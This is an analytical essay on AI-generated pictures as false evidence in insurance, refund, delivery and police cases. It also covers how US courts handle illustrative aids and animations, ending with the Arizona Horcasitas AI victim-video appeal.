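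A request for a particular past date, in the corner of the picture or in the file's data, is a stronger clue, because investigators rely on dates. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3332271* (2022), an insurer concluded that a claim for a stolen laptop was fraudulent because data in two photographs of it gave a date after the reported theft. The claimant said this was the upload date. The insurer recorded a fraud marker, and the claimant and his wife later lost a mortgage because of it. The ombudsman overturned the finding, partly because such data can change without the owner knowing, but left open whether the theft was real.

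A request for no watermark means little by itself, since a visible mark can spoil a poster. It means more if the user also wants the invisible provenance data removed, because that data doesn't affect how the picture looks and removing it mainly helps to hide how the file was made.

The clearest sign that a picture will be used to support a damage claim is that the user pastes in the description from the claim form and asks for a picture that matches it. A request for the same dent from three sides, with a coin beside it for scale, also suggests this use, because those views would help someone assessing the damage but would be of little use to friends.

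An uploaded photograph can also suggest how the picture will be used. Allianz UK (2026) describes a fraudster who claimed for an accident that never happened by taking a picture of a van from its owner's business page, using AI to add a crack to the bumper, and submitting it with a false repair invoice for about £1,000. Admiral, another British insurer, has found people changing the number plate on a picture of a damaged car to claim twice, according to Autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims*. Many people blur a number plate for privacy, but there are far fewer honest reasons to replace it with a different readable one.

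### How much "this really happened" is worth

The driver may add that the collision really happened. This is weak evidence that it did, since a liar could say the same thing. But it makes it less likely that the picture is for a game or an advertisement, because people who want pictures for those purposes rarely say that the event was real.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people ask for a picture of a dented car door. Sixty want it for fiction or advertising, 30 want an honest illustration of a real event, and 10 want false evidence. If 5% of the first group and half of each other group say "this really happened", the people who say it are 3 who want fiction or advertising, 15 who want an honest illustration and 5 who want false evidence. Among these 23 people, the share who want an honest illustration is about 65%, up from 30%, and the share who want false evidence is about 22%, up from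 10%. The statement makes both uses more likely, but it doesn't help tell them apart, because an honest illustration is still three times as likely as false evidence.

A more specific clue, such as a request for a phone-camera look, does separate people who want false evidence from everyone else. If 60% of the people who want false evidence ask for that look, but only 5% of everyone else does, then about 77% of those who both ask for it and say "this really happened" want false evidence. So a system should not treat "this really happened" as reassurance and stop looking for other clues.

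The statement also moves some responsibility to the user. If someone lies about both the event and the purpose, and nothing in the request reveals the lie, most of the blame belongs to the liar, as it would if a print shop unknowingly copied a forged invoice. But the driver in the example hasn't lied to the system. She has truthfully said that a van hit her car, and has said nothing about passing the picture off as a photograph. If the request makes that plan obvious, her honesty about the collision doesn't excuse the system for helping.

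The adjuster sees only the picture, not what the driver told the system, and would take it for a recording whether or not the driver had said the event was real.

Honest people can get into trouble for documents they make themselves, even when every word is accurate. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5955441*, a woman whose apartment had water damage retyped a builder's quotes because the originals did not display properly. She kept the work and prices the same, but her insurer treated the documents as fraudulent and refused part of the claim. The ombudsman told the insurer to reconsider and to pay her £500 for distress. She won because she had screenshots of her messages with the builder and could give the builder's details. A person who submits a generated photograph has no original to produce. Hughes (2026), in *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*,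 argues that both technology providers and insurers need to act.

### When to ask a question

Some requests make the picture's use clear enough that the AI doesn't need to ask. A user who wants a picture of a flooded kitchen "to upload to my insurer as the photo from that night" has already said that the insurer will see it, take it for a real photo and use it to assess a claim. Asking about the purpose would mostly prompt the user to invent a more acceptable one. If the user then says that the picture is really for a novel, the first explanation still counts. A request for a watercolour of the same kitchen for a family history is just as clearly acceptable.

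One question is worth asking when an honest use and a deceptive use are both plausible and the answer would change what the system makes. A request for "a photo of the damage" is a good example, partly because many people say "photo" when they mean any realistic picture. The system could ask, "Who is this for, and will they know that AI made it?" This covers both the audience and what they are likely to infer from the picture. "Is this for an insurance claim?" is a worse question because the user can tell which answer to avoid.

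Dishonest users can lie, so the question is mainly useful for honest ones. Insurance News' *‘Amateurish’ AI images a feature of exaggerated claims* reports that, according to Admiral, many people don't realise that exaggerating a claim is a type of fraud. If the driver answers that her insurer wants pictures, the system can explain the danger before she sends anything. More questions would add little, because the system can't check those answers either. When the reply is vague, a drawing will usually serve an honest purpose but would be nearly useless as a fake photograph.

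### Claims, refunds, deliveries and rentals

Insurers publish large fraud figures, but it is hard to tell from them how much fraud involves AI. Aviva detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, according to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026). Admiral's total rose by 71%, from £50.9 million in 2024 to £86.8 million in 2025. Both totals cover fraud of every kind. A source quoted by Insurance Times says that nobody consistently measures how often the evidence is fraudulent. VentaVid, a company in the field, traced the popular figure of a 300% rise in deepfake claims to a May 2024 statement in which Allianz UK counted cases involving ordinary photo-editing apps.

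Allianz UK received an £80,000 claim for a kitchen whose whole floor was supposedly under water. The ripples in the photograph were inconsistent and the reflections did not match the cabinets. Investigators found that the kitchen had never flooded. The company also receives photographs in which AI has exaggerated the damage, though the event itself may well be real. A Lithuanian insurer also distinguishes between exaggerating real damage and inventing it in ELTA's *Draudikai*, a news agency report from November 2026, and warns that both can lead to criminal liability.

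Few of the published cases involve someone like the driver, whose loss is real and who wants a picture showing only what happened. Such cases may be rare, or insurers may seldom catch them, since investigators often expose a fake by showing that the loss never occurred.

Refund claims raise the same issue on a smaller scale. In late 2025 a customer of a Chinese crab seller falsely claimed that the crabs had arrived dead and sent videos that appeared to show this. The number of males and females changed between the videos, and one crab had nine legs. Police concluded that the videos were fabricated and detained the buyer for eight days.

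Delivery companies use photographs to decide whether a courier has done the job. In December 2025 a DoorDash customer in Austin, Texas, reported that a driver had marked an order as delivered and sent an apparently AI-made picture of it at the front door. The customer said the order never arrived, and DoorDash removed the driver's account. Suppose instead that a courier left the food but forgot to take the photograph. A fabricated picture would then show a true event, but if a passer-by stole the food, the customer would face a false record of where the courier had left it.

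With AI-made receipts, it is often unknown whether the purchase happened. AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, said that such receipts were about 14% of the fraudulent documents it found in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. Some of the people who submitted them may have bought the lunch and lost the receipt. But an employer takes a receipt as the restaurant's record of the sale, and a generated one is only the employee's claim made to look like that record. The employee could make the same claim honestly in a signed note saying that the receipt is lost.

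In a rental dispute, the person who took the photographs may also be the one claiming damage. SAS, which sells fraud-detection software, demonstrates the risk with three pictures in *AI can create fake rental damage*. AI had added a small crack to a coffee table in one and a coffee stain to an armchair in another. The third, of smashed glass, was real. According to SAS, 40% of people could not tell which ones were fake. The company's *The new face of insurance fraud* also warns about photographs in which someone has used AI to exaggerate real but minor damage, such as a scratched bumper. A host who asks an AI system to "show the crack more clearly" may mean no harm, but the guest could end up paying for damage the system added.

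### Police pictures

In the summer of 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, seized drugs from a house, and an officer asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge to a photograph of them. According to the Sun Journal, the software also changed the writing on the packaging and hid or removed some of the items. Bangor Daily News (2025) reported that the words "Diablo" and "Suboxone" had become unreadable and some packages had shrunk. Hundreds of people commented on the garbled text. The department at first denied using AI and suggested that the packaging was foreign, but hours later it published the original photograph and explained what had happened. The police chief said the department would stop posting pictures of evidence.

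The event was real, and the officer's reason for the edit, the badge, was harmless. But the public would use the picture to see what the police had found. A system will miss this if it considers only the requested change, so it also has to consider what viewers will take the whole picture to be.

Other police forces have made similar mistakes. In June 2026, Vancouver police used software to remove the names of accused people from a photograph of seized drugs and cash. The edited version appeared to show $50 bills marked "20", as Steacy (2026) reports in *Vancouver police explain ‘made with AI’ image of seized drugs, cash*. A commenter asked, "Hey so are we faking evidence now?" The police replaced the picture with a cropped copy of the original, which hid the names without adding false details.

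In Auckland that September, a police staff member used AI on a blurry photograph of a recovered bass guitar. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026) explains that the software put the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, on a Fender worth $4,299. Readers thought the police had the value wrong. Nobody lost money, but the same mistake in an insurance file could have cost the owner most of the payout.

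Pictures of suspects have a different use, because police want viewers to act on them. In Goodyear, Arizona, officers interviewed a witness, made a basic sketch and then had ChatGPT turn it into a lifelike but invented face, according to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025). They did this for two apparently real crimes in 2025, an attempt to grab a young woman and a shooting. Gizmodo's *Arizona Cops Are Now Using AI-Generated ‘Mugshots’ to Sketch Crime Suspects* reported that neither image had led to an arrest by December of that year.

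ABC15 reported that the department told the public the first image did not show a real person. The department describes the images as investigative tools, not grounds for arrest, and it received far more tips than a sketch usually brings. However, an expert interviewed by Phoenix New Times (2025) thinks that viewers treat a hand-drawn sketch with some caution but may be too confident about a photorealistic face. Someone who knows that AI made the picture may still assume that the witness described the shape of the nose. If the generator added that detail, detectives could question an innocent man because his nose matches.

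Altering a real image of a suspect carries a similar risk. *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (Weston, 2026) reports that the sheriff of Martin County, North Carolina, ended the practice in September 2026 after withdrawing an AI-altered image connected with a speedway break-in that police treated as real.

### Sorting the three uses of the driver's picture

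The four questions separate the driver's three possible uses, although her message is the same each time.

| Use | Viewer and inference | Decision | Who could suffer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claim | An adjuster who takes it for a recording | Whether to pay, and how much | The insurer, other claimants and the driver | False evidence |
| Small-claims hearing | A judge who knows that someone made it | How to understand her account | The van's owner | Illustration |
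| Post to friends | Friends who know that AI made it | Very little | Anyone the picture seems to identify | Illustration |

If she told the adjuster that AI had made the picture, it would no longer be false evidence, but it would hardly help. The adjuster needs to know how deep the dent was, and the depth shown in the picture is invented. The garage's invoice is much better evidence of what the repair involved.

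A diagram is still the better choice for the hearing, because a close-up of a dented door would not show the judge where the car stood or which way the van came. If she included the generated close-up in her exhibits as a photograph, she would mislead the judge, just as she would have misled the adjuster.

The picture she posts to friends can also be put to a different use. If she shares it with a neighbourhood group and asks who recognises the van or its driver, strangers will decide whom to suspect based partly on invented details.

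## How courts separate illustration from proof

The driver can show a fabricated picture at her small-claims hearing because the judge will know it is fabricated. Courts have long let witnesses use drawings and models on the same basis, and American judges have accepted computer-made exhibits since the 1970s. They have even allowed animations of killings in which some details were guesses. One reason is that other people at a trial have the chance and the motive to expose the guesses.

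### Aids and evidence

A photograph of a room can prove that a table stood in a particular spot, even if no witness mentioned the table. A sketch drawn to help jurors follow a witness can't prove anything the witness didn't say, because all of its value comes from the testimony. *Substantive, Demonstrative, or Illustrative?* (Bradley, 2026), a guide for Colorado lawyers, describes a third kind of exhibit that falls between these. If a killer allegedly wore gloves of a certain brand and size, jurors may examine an identical pair to judge whether they would fit the defendant. The killer never wore this pair, but jurors can still learn something from it that no witness has told them.

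Bradley calls the spare gloves demonstrative and the sketch illustrative. Many courts use "demonstrative evidence" for both, and in the best-known animation cases the term means an illustrative aid.

A judge who treats the driver's picture as an aid should learn nothing from it that the driver hasn't said. If the picture shows a broken door handle that the driver never mentioned, the judge has no evidence that the handle was broken.

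### Rule 107

Federal Rule of Evidence 107 has governed illustrative aids in United States federal courts since December 2024. A judge may allow an aid that helps the judge or jury understand evidence or argument, unless the dangers of unfair prejudice, confusion about the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay or wasted time substantially outweigh its usefulness. This test favours the party offering the aid, because a judge can allow it even if its risks slightly outweigh its benefits. Bradley still expects judges to exclude aids more readily than evidence. The jury has to receive the underlying information in some other form anyway, so it loses little without the aid.

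The rule also states that an aid is not evidence. Jurors may not have it while they deliberate unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. Where practicable, the aid must go into the trial record so that an appeal court can see what the jury saw.

In a note to *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, the committee behind the rule warned that a party might prepare an aid to distort or oversimplify the evidence, and particularly that an aid "might appear to be substantive evidence of a disputed event". If the dangers are serious enough, the judge should forbid the aid or order changes to it. People could easily mistake a photorealistic picture of a collision for evidence of it, though few would make that mistake with a bar chart.

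The evidence lawyers exchange before trial doesn't usually include aids, so one side can present a complicated aid before the other has had time to study it. The committee nevertheless left judges to decide whether to require notice, because aids vary so much and early disclosure can give away a party's argument. It was stricter about letting jurors have an aid during deliberations, when they might give too much weight to the witness who used it or misunderstand its purpose. If a judge allows it, either side can insist that the jury be instructed that the aid doesn't prove anything.

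*How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025) reports at least 18 decisions discussing the new rule on illustrative aids by September 2025. In one, the Court of Federal Claims saw no contradiction in letting a party show charts and tables while refusing to rely on them as evidence. In another, a New York court considered videos assembled from screenshots of two computer programs. The videos could be evidence if someone authenticated the screenshots, and otherwise could serve as illustrative aids.

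An appeal court also let a patent verdict stand even though the jurors had taken one side's chart into the jury room. The chart did not differ materially from evidence they already had, so any error was harmless. A generated picture would be harder to excuse in this way, because it nearly always shows things that no witness described.

The video animation in *Williams v. Tregre* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, is closer to the kind of picture an AI system might make. The plaintiffs, who were suing over a deputy's use of force, wanted to show it to the jury. The defendants objected that it used facts selectively. The judge allowed it during witnesses' testimony if the plaintiffs laid a foundation and made clear to the jury that it was "an illustration and not a recreation". The judge did not allow it in the plaintiffs' opening statement, when jurors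 would have no testimony to compare it with, or let it become evidence or go to the jury room. The judge did not decide whose version of the encounter was right. The defendants could cross-examine any witness who used the animation and ask for a cautionary instruction.

Rule 107 binds only federal courts, but states can copy it. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 107. Illustrative Aids*, in effect since 1 March 2026, repeats the federal rule's main provisions. Colorado has no equivalent yet, but Bradley thinks judges there can weigh the same dangers under their general power to control how parties present evidence.

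### Animation and simulation

Courts use "animation" for moving images that illustrate a witness's existing opinion or account, and "simulation" for a computer calculation that produces a new conclusion about what happened. In a simulation, an engineer might enter a building's height and materials and an earthquake's magnitude into a program that calculates the damage.

The two therefore need different foundations. A witness must confirm that an animation fairly and accurately shows the opinion or account, and the opinion itself must be admissible. For a simulation, someone must also show that the method of calculation is sound. In California, for example, any new scientific technique behind a simulation must be generally accepted by the relevant scientists.

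In *Jensen v. Crete Carrier* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah considered both kinds of exhibit in a case about a cyclist and a truck. The judge questioned the cyclist's reconstruction expert without the jury present and found the method behind the simulations reliable under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. The trucking company could challenge the truck's assumed weight in cross-examination. The judge also allowed the expert to use seven videos of other trucks turning into the same terminal as illustrations, although the makes, models and loads differed.

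Courts consider an exhibit's purpose as well as the technique used to make it. The Rule 107 committee lists computer simulations as possible illustrative aids, so a party may be able to use one only to explain an idea.

An AI-generated image fits neither category well. If the driver types in her account and the system draws it, the picture is meant to depict what she remembers, as an animation would. But the generator also sets the depth of the dent, which she doesn't remember. That makes the picture more like a simulation, because a program has supplied a conclusion that no witness reached. Yet nobody entered the van's speed or weight, and the dent didn't come from the kind of physical calculation that makes a simulation worth considering. If a court treated the picture as an animation, the driver would have to vouch for details she doesn't remember. Courts have begun to encounter AI-made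 depictions, as in the Arizona case *State v. Horcasitas*, and there are draft federal rules on AI evidence, but the older cases on animation already address much of the problem.

### *Commonwealth v. Serge*

On 15 January 2001 Michael Serge, a former lieutenant of detectives in Scranton, Pennsylvania, shot his wife Jennifer three times at their home, killing her. Serge said she had attacked him with a knife and that he had been too drunk to form an intent to kill. The prosecution said he had used his police experience to stage the scene by moving her body close to a knife he had put on the floor. In *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006), the state's Supreme Court had to decide for the first time whether jurors could watch a computer animation of the prosecution's theory of a crime.

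The animation showed the opinions of two experts. Gary Ross, a forensic pathologist, studied the wounds, the paths of the bullets and the absence of soot or gunpowder, and concluded that the first shot would have made the victim collapse to her knees. A mark on her left cheek was consistent with a fall of 18 to 24 inches onto her glasses. Brad Beach, a state trooper, reconstructed the crime scene. Other officers testified about the physical evidence and the measurements they had taken in the house.

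Randy Matzkanin, of 21st Century Forensic Animations, turned this material into pictures. He used photographs for details such as colour but relied mainly on the measurements. For the people, he used the company's stock figures, which were not likenesses of the Serges. He sent a rough draft to the prosecution, then changed it so often to match the experts' opinions that he couldn't remember how many versions there had been. The work took nearly eleven months and produced about fifteen seconds of animation.

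Well before the trial, the prosecution asked for permission to show the animation. After a hearing, the judge allowed it on three conditions. The prosecution had to establish that the animation fairly and accurately depicted the experts' testimony, remove anything inflammatory and disclose the animation to the defence in advance. The finished version showed where the two people were and the path of each bullet, and the experts could rotate the view to explain the angles. It had no sound, facial expressions, blood or wounds, and its figures did not move in a lifelike way.

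Before the jurors watched the animation, the judge explained how it differed from a simulation and told them that it illustrated the prosecution's version of events. He told them not to "confuse art with reality" and said the animation was only as good as the testimony and assumptions behind it. He compared it to a witness sketching a series of drawings and flicking through the pages. He repeated the main points at the end of the trial. The jury convicted Serge of first-degree murder.

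On appeal, Serge argued that the evidence did not support much of what the jurors saw. He objected to the kneeling victim, the position of her left arm, his own position, his two-handed grip on the gun, his combat-style crouch and the knife that appeared only in the last scene. The Supreme Court held that the animation passed a three-part test. An animation must fairly and accurately represent the evidence it claims to portray, it must be relevant, and the danger of unfair prejudice must not outweigh its value.

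The court's reasons are stronger for some details than for others. Ross's findings supported the kneeling pose, and the prosecution's whole theory was that the knife appeared late. For the crouch and the grip, the court relied on Matzkanin's more general assurance that the poses stayed within the experts' findings, though he could not guarantee that they were completely accurate. It accepted that no reconstruction would show the exact position of each finger, and that some positions were arbitrary choices. But a man in a firing stance looks deliberate, and the jury had to decide whether Serge had acted deliberately. The court answered that Serge's lawyer had been able to question Matzkanin and the experts about these choices in front of the jury.

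The court also held that persuasiveness alone is no reason to exclude an animation. Judges weigh unfair prejudice, and an exhibit isn't unfair just because it makes a sound opinion more convincing. The court was somewhat reassured by an experiment in which computer graphics had little measurable effect on jurors. Researchers have continued to study how such graphics affect jurors.

Three justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Cappy would have required a pre-trial hearing and a jury instruction whenever the prosecution in a criminal case uses an animation. Justice Castille pointed out that a computer drawing is not neutral, since people had modified this one until it satisfied the prosecution's witnesses. He thought jurors could have got an equivalent picture from testimony and diagrams. Justice Eakin objected to special rules for animations because he considered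 them little different in law from other drawings or charts.

The justices also disagreed about what to do when the defence cannot afford its own animation. The prosecution's animation had apparently cost between $10,000 and $20,000, while Serge's entire publicly funded defence budget was $10,000. He had not raised this at trial, so the court could not grant him relief, but the majority said that judges should consider such a gap and could exclude the animation or fund the defence if the imbalance caused undue prejudice. Castille thought exclusion might be wisest when the defence could not afford an equivalent. Eakin answered that what a jury may see depends on relevance, and that a poor defendant should ask the court for funds instead.

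### *People v. Duenas*

California's Supreme Court followed similar reasoning in *People v. Duenas* (2012), the case mentioned earlier about the killing of a sheriff's deputy. Carley Ward, an expert in injury biomechanics, and her son Parris Ward made the animation. They inspected the patrol car and the deputy's bulletproof vest and consulted the coroner and a blood-spatter expert, and Parris Ward measured the street with a surveyor's tool. The animation consisted mostly of still images with a moving viewpoint. Red lines marked the bullets' paths, and the figures had blank faces. Unlike the animation in *Serge*, it alternated with colour photographs from the autopsy.

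The defence argued that the animation was speculative because it placed the gunman where police had found the shell casings, which could have bounced or been kicked by officers or paramedics. The court replied that the animation only had to represent the expert's opinion accurately, and that the defence could have contested at trial whether the opinion was right.

Parris Ward had admitted that the order of the last three shots was arbitrary. The court accepted this partly because those shots injured nobody, so their order had no bearing on whether the killing was premeditated. An arbitrary order might have been more serious for the earlier shots, but Carley Ward had based their sequence on the deputy's probable body position for each wound, and it matched an eyewitness's account. In closing, the prosecutor relied on Ward's testimony to argue that Duenas had looked the deputy in the face before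 firing the fatal shot, and he reminded jurors that the animation did not show exact positions.

An animation can meet this standard and still be wrong about what happened. The standard protects jurors only if the opinion has enough support and somebody tests it.

### Animations that went too far

In 2006, the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals considered a case in which an expert's opinion had too little support. Gary White died from a single gunshot outside the home he shared with his fiancée, Laura Dunkle. In some of her accounts he shot himself, and in others the gun went off while she was trying to stop him. A state expert, Iris Dalley, showed the jury four animations. Three showed versions of Dunkle's story, which Dalley rejected, and the fourth showed Dunkle shooting White as he stood with his arms at his sides.

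In an earlier Oklahoma case, the court had approved animations because the bullets had passed through the victim into a car seat and side panels, so experts could work out the body's position. The bullet that hit White struck no other solid surface, and nobody ever found it. Dalley assumed that White had fallen straight backwards, so she "stood the body back up on his feet" in the animation. She put the gun 12 inches from his chest because a colleague thought that distance best fit the powder marks, but the medical examiner's range was from several millimetres to three or four feet.

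The first animation showed White holding the gun a foot in front of his own chest while Dunkle looked on. She had said that he shot himself, but she had never described that scene. The court concluded that the prosecution had presented weak versions of her story so that, once they were refuted, the fourth animation would look like the only remaining explanation. The animations gave "an air of technical and scientific certainty" to a comparison of her statements with other evidence. The trial judge had given the jury no instruction about them, and the court did not think the defense's thorough cross-examination of Dalley was enough. It ordered a new trial because of the animations and because the prosecution had used irrelevant evidence about Dunkle's character, including suggestions of witchcraft. It also wrote a standard instruction for future cases, which tells jurors that such an exhibit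 is not a recording of the event.

In a partial dissent in *Dunkle v. State*, Judge Lumpkin wrote that there was no danger that jurors would mistake the re-enactments for actual images of the crime. He was probably right, but his point doesn't answer the majority's concern. Jurors can know that a picture is an illustration and still overestimate how much its maker knew. If they see a gun 12 inches from a man's chest, they may think someone has established the distance.

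In 2015, Allen Pugh drove his truck over William Delorme in a car park in Abilene, Texas. Pugh said that Delorme had lunged at his window with a knife. The tracks showed that the truck had accelerated for 85 feet without slowing, and marks and DNA underneath it showed that Delorme's body had passed from front to back. A police reconstruction expert made four animations, each shorter than eight seconds. The trial judge allowed the three with outside views but excluded the one from the driver's seat as too speculative about what Pugh had seen. Texas's highest criminal court unanimously upheld the use of the other three. In *The new drawing board and Pugh v. State*, Lindsey (2022), who argued the appeal for the prosecution, recalls conceding that the judge had probably been right to exclude the fourth.

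Pugh complained that the figure of Delorme had no knife. The court answered that the figure was a featureless marker of where the truck struck Delorme and conveyed nothing about how he had behaved. This answer worked because the figure was crude. A photorealistic figure would have to be shown either with a knife or without one, and either choice would favor one side's account.

Lindsey contrasts Pugh's case with two related Texas cases about a shootout among at least four people. The animation in the Texas cases showed details that contradicted witnesses or that its makers had fabricated, partly because the computer had too little memory. Image generators fill in details for a different technical reason, but the evidential problem is much the same.

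### Cheap pictures and poorer litigants

The majority in *Serge* expected the money problem to shrink as computer graphics became cheaper. *Admitting AI Art as Demonstrative Evidence* argues for AI images on the same basis. In the early 2000s, custom illustrations for a trial could easily cost thousands of dollars, and animations tens of thousands. Lawyers who couldn't afford these borrowed illustrated library books or used their children's old toys, and one ran into a courtroom wall to explain a crash test. About 80% of criminal defendants in the United States qualify as indigent. If a prosecutor can show an animation and a public defender can't, the jury may find the prosecution's account much easier to follow.

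This is a good argument for making drawings cheaper. A person who struggles to explain a junction in words could have a clear plan of it within minutes, and someone in a wheelchair could show how a shop's entrance looked from their height. But most of the work in *Serge* came before or after the drawing. Officers measured the room and experts formed opinions about the wounds, then they corrected draft after draft. An AI image generator replaces Matzkanin's software, but the poorer side still has no pathologist.

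Judge Walker, who agreed with the outcome in Pugh's case, urged defence lawyers to ask courts to pay for defence experts and animations. Lindsey, writing from the prosecution's side, agrees that funds matter but says money can't buy an honest expert opinion that the facts don't support. A free picture can't supply that opinion either, but it can make an unsupported version of events look as finished as a supported one. This may help one poor litigant and hurt another whose opponent has the same tool.

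In the note's second example, someone threw away the broken bottle from a bar fight before the police arrived, and a public defender wants to show the jury what it looked like. The generator would have to fill in how long and sharp the broken edges were. If the prosecution says the bottle was a deadly weapon, the jury might decide that question based on the picture.

A party may also have to call a witness who can explain how the picture was made. In a case about a collision between ships, a federal court required the employee who had made an animation to attend for a "vigorous cross-examination", because the navigation experts could not explain how he had prepared it. An image generator can't testify. The note suggests that a written certificate from the AI company might be enough, under a rule that lets parties authenticate the output of electronic systems without a live witness. Such a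 certificate might describe how the software works, but it couldn't show that the picture is accurate, because nobody at the company knows what the bottle looked like.

Anyone can make a simple drawing, and courts readily accept them. Bradley describes a Colorado prosecution in which officers used hand-drawn diagrams of a basement where they had been in a standoff with the defendant. The officers' diagrams differed slightly, but the appeal court saw no error. A tidy AI-drawn plan would be as useful as a realistic scene for most of what a poorer litigant needs to explain, and it would contain fewer details to defend.

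### Outside the courtroom

When a person asks a chatbot for a picture at home, most of these protections are missing or much weaker.

| Safeguard | In court | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A witness who adopts the picture | Testifies that it matches their account | The user can compare it with memory, but viewers may never be able to ask the user about it |
| Notice | The judge can make a party disclose it before trial | The person it may harm usually doesn't know that it exists |
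| An opponent | Has a reason to look for mistakes | Takes no part in the conversation |
| Cross-examination | Brings out which details are guesses | The system can ask, but can't test the answers |
| A judge | Hears both sides and can exclude the picture or order changes | The system can refuse or suggest changes, but hears one side |
| An instruction | Reaches jurors before they see the picture | A caption may not stay with the file |

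Judges can tolerate arbitrary details because of these protections. In *Serge*, the court's answer to a doubtful crouch was that the defence could ask about it. An insurance adjuster who receives the driver's picture as an ordinary photograph has no reason to ask which parts are guesses, and the van's owner is not there to object. An AI system that adopted the courts' standard of a fair and accurate picture of someone's account would therefore lack the protections that help make that standard safe.

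A chatbot's position is closest to Matzkanin's. He drew what others told him and did not decide whether it was true, but he had measurements and experts who sent back drawings that contained mistakes. A chatbot usually has only the user, who may not notice that the picture goes beyond what they said. It can partly make up for this by listing what it had to invent and asking the user to correct or remove it. The user can then adopt the picture somewhat as a witness would, though a dishonest user could approve anything.

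Some pictures will be used in court, where the safeguards exist. At the small-claims hearing, the driver can testify about what she remembers, the van's owner can challenge her, and the judge can ask questions. But there may be no lawyers and no jury to instruct, so more depends on her being open about the picture. She should show it to the other side beforehand, tell the judge that AI made it, and say which parts she remembers. It would also help to keep her original request and the earlier versions, in case someone asks where a detail came from.

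## AI-made depictions and enhanced recordings in court

The figures in the *Serge* animation never spoke, and two experts explained in court what each pose was based on. In Arizona in 2025, a family showed a judge a much more lifelike video in which a dead man seemed to forgive his killer. It began with a statement that AI had made it, but an appeals court later threw out the killer's sentence because the judge had relied on the video.

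### The video in *State v. Horcasitas*

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation at a stoplight in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Pelkey, who was 37 and unarmed, had got out of his truck and was walking towards Horcasitas's vehicle, according to an Associated Press report in The Akron Legal News. Horcasitas said he acted in self-defence. A first jury found him guilty, but the verdicts did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter in 2025.

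In many American courts, a victim's relatives can tell the judge before sentencing how the crime has affected them. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had been thinking about her statement since the first trial in 2023. She told NPR that she struggled to write it but kept imagining what her brother would say (OPB, *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*, 2025). She wrote a script for him, and the family used AI to make a likeness of him speak it.

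At the sentencing hearing on 1 May 2025, nine relatives and friends spoke before Wales played the video. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes much of what the appeals court later wrote about it. Wales had the figure introduce itself as a "version" of Pelkey that was "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. The video also included real footage of him. The figure told the judge that the video was "a true representation" of who Pelkey had been, unlike the portrayal of him in court. It told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness and that in another life the two men "probably could have been friends". It didn't ask for a particular sentence.

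The judge, Todd Lang, said, "I loved that AI." He felt that it was genuine, and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas" reflected the character he had heard about that day. He also said, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." Prosecutors had asked for nine years for the manslaughter, and the defence for seven. Lang imposed ten and a half, the longest term he could impose because the state had not alleged any aggravating factors.

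It is hard to tell how the video affected that number. A message of forgiveness would seem to favour a shorter sentence, yet Lang went above the prosecutors' figure. But according to Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, he let Horcasitas serve it at the same time as a sentence of more than two years for endangerment, which made the total shorter than the state had requested.

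### What the appeals court decided

Horcasitas's lawyer filed a notice of appeal on the day of the hearing, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals docket in *State v. Horcasitas* (2026). On 30 September 2026, three judges upheld the manslaughter conviction but vacated the sentence and ordered resentencing. No Arizona court had previously ruled on an AI depiction of a victim in this setting.

Horcasitas faced a difficult test because nobody on his side had objected when Wales played the video. An objection gives a judge a chance to correct a mistake immediately, and Lang might have agreed to disregard the video. When a defendant doesn't object, Arizona's appeal courts look only for fundamental error. The Arizona Court of Appeals (2025) applied the same rule in an unrelated assault case, requiring the defendant to prove both that there was an error and that it was fundamental. Under *State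 v. Escalante*, the 2018 decision behind this rule, an error is fundamental if it goes to the foundation of the case, takes away a right essential to the defence, or is so serious that a fair trial was impossible. In the first two situations, the defendant must also prove that the error was prejudicial.

The court held that Horcasitas had met this test. It could not say exactly how the video had affected the sentence but saw "no question it played a role", and concluded that relying on the video had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. The state had argued that Lang did not consider the video when he set the sentence, but this was hard to reconcile with his remarks. The court's reasoning is weakest on whether the video lengthened the sentence, since Lang might have imposed the same term without it. But a future defendant who objects in time should find an appeal easier to win, because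 he would not have to show fundamental error.

The defence may have had little chance to prepare an objection. It isn't clear whether the judge or the lawyers in the case knew beforehand that the video was AI-made. The county prosecutor's office said it knew the family would address the court, but not in what form. The family's lawyers said Arizona law doesn't require victims to disclose their statements in advance.

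The court compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose* that showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. In 2013 Arizona's Supreme Court had treated those photographs as close to the limit of what is fair at sentencing. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) quotes the court's view that the AI video "crossed that line" because, unlike the photographs, it "does not reflect actual events". Pelkey had never said the words in the video. The court described it as a depiction of him and his thoughts drawn from "the imaginings of the victim's sister".

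The same reasoning explains why the court did not object to the real footage in the video. A clip of Pelkey talking or laughing shows something he did, however carefully his family chose it. Lang could learn from it what Pelkey was like, and the defence could have pointed to anything the clip left out. The synthetic part could only show Lang what Wales believed about her brother.

### Why no disclaimer could help

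The video disclosed at the start that AI had made it, which is the usual remedy for a fabricated picture. The court still objected that the video presented Wales's words as Pelkey's own, and wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error." It said the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family thought Pelkey would have said and his own voice.

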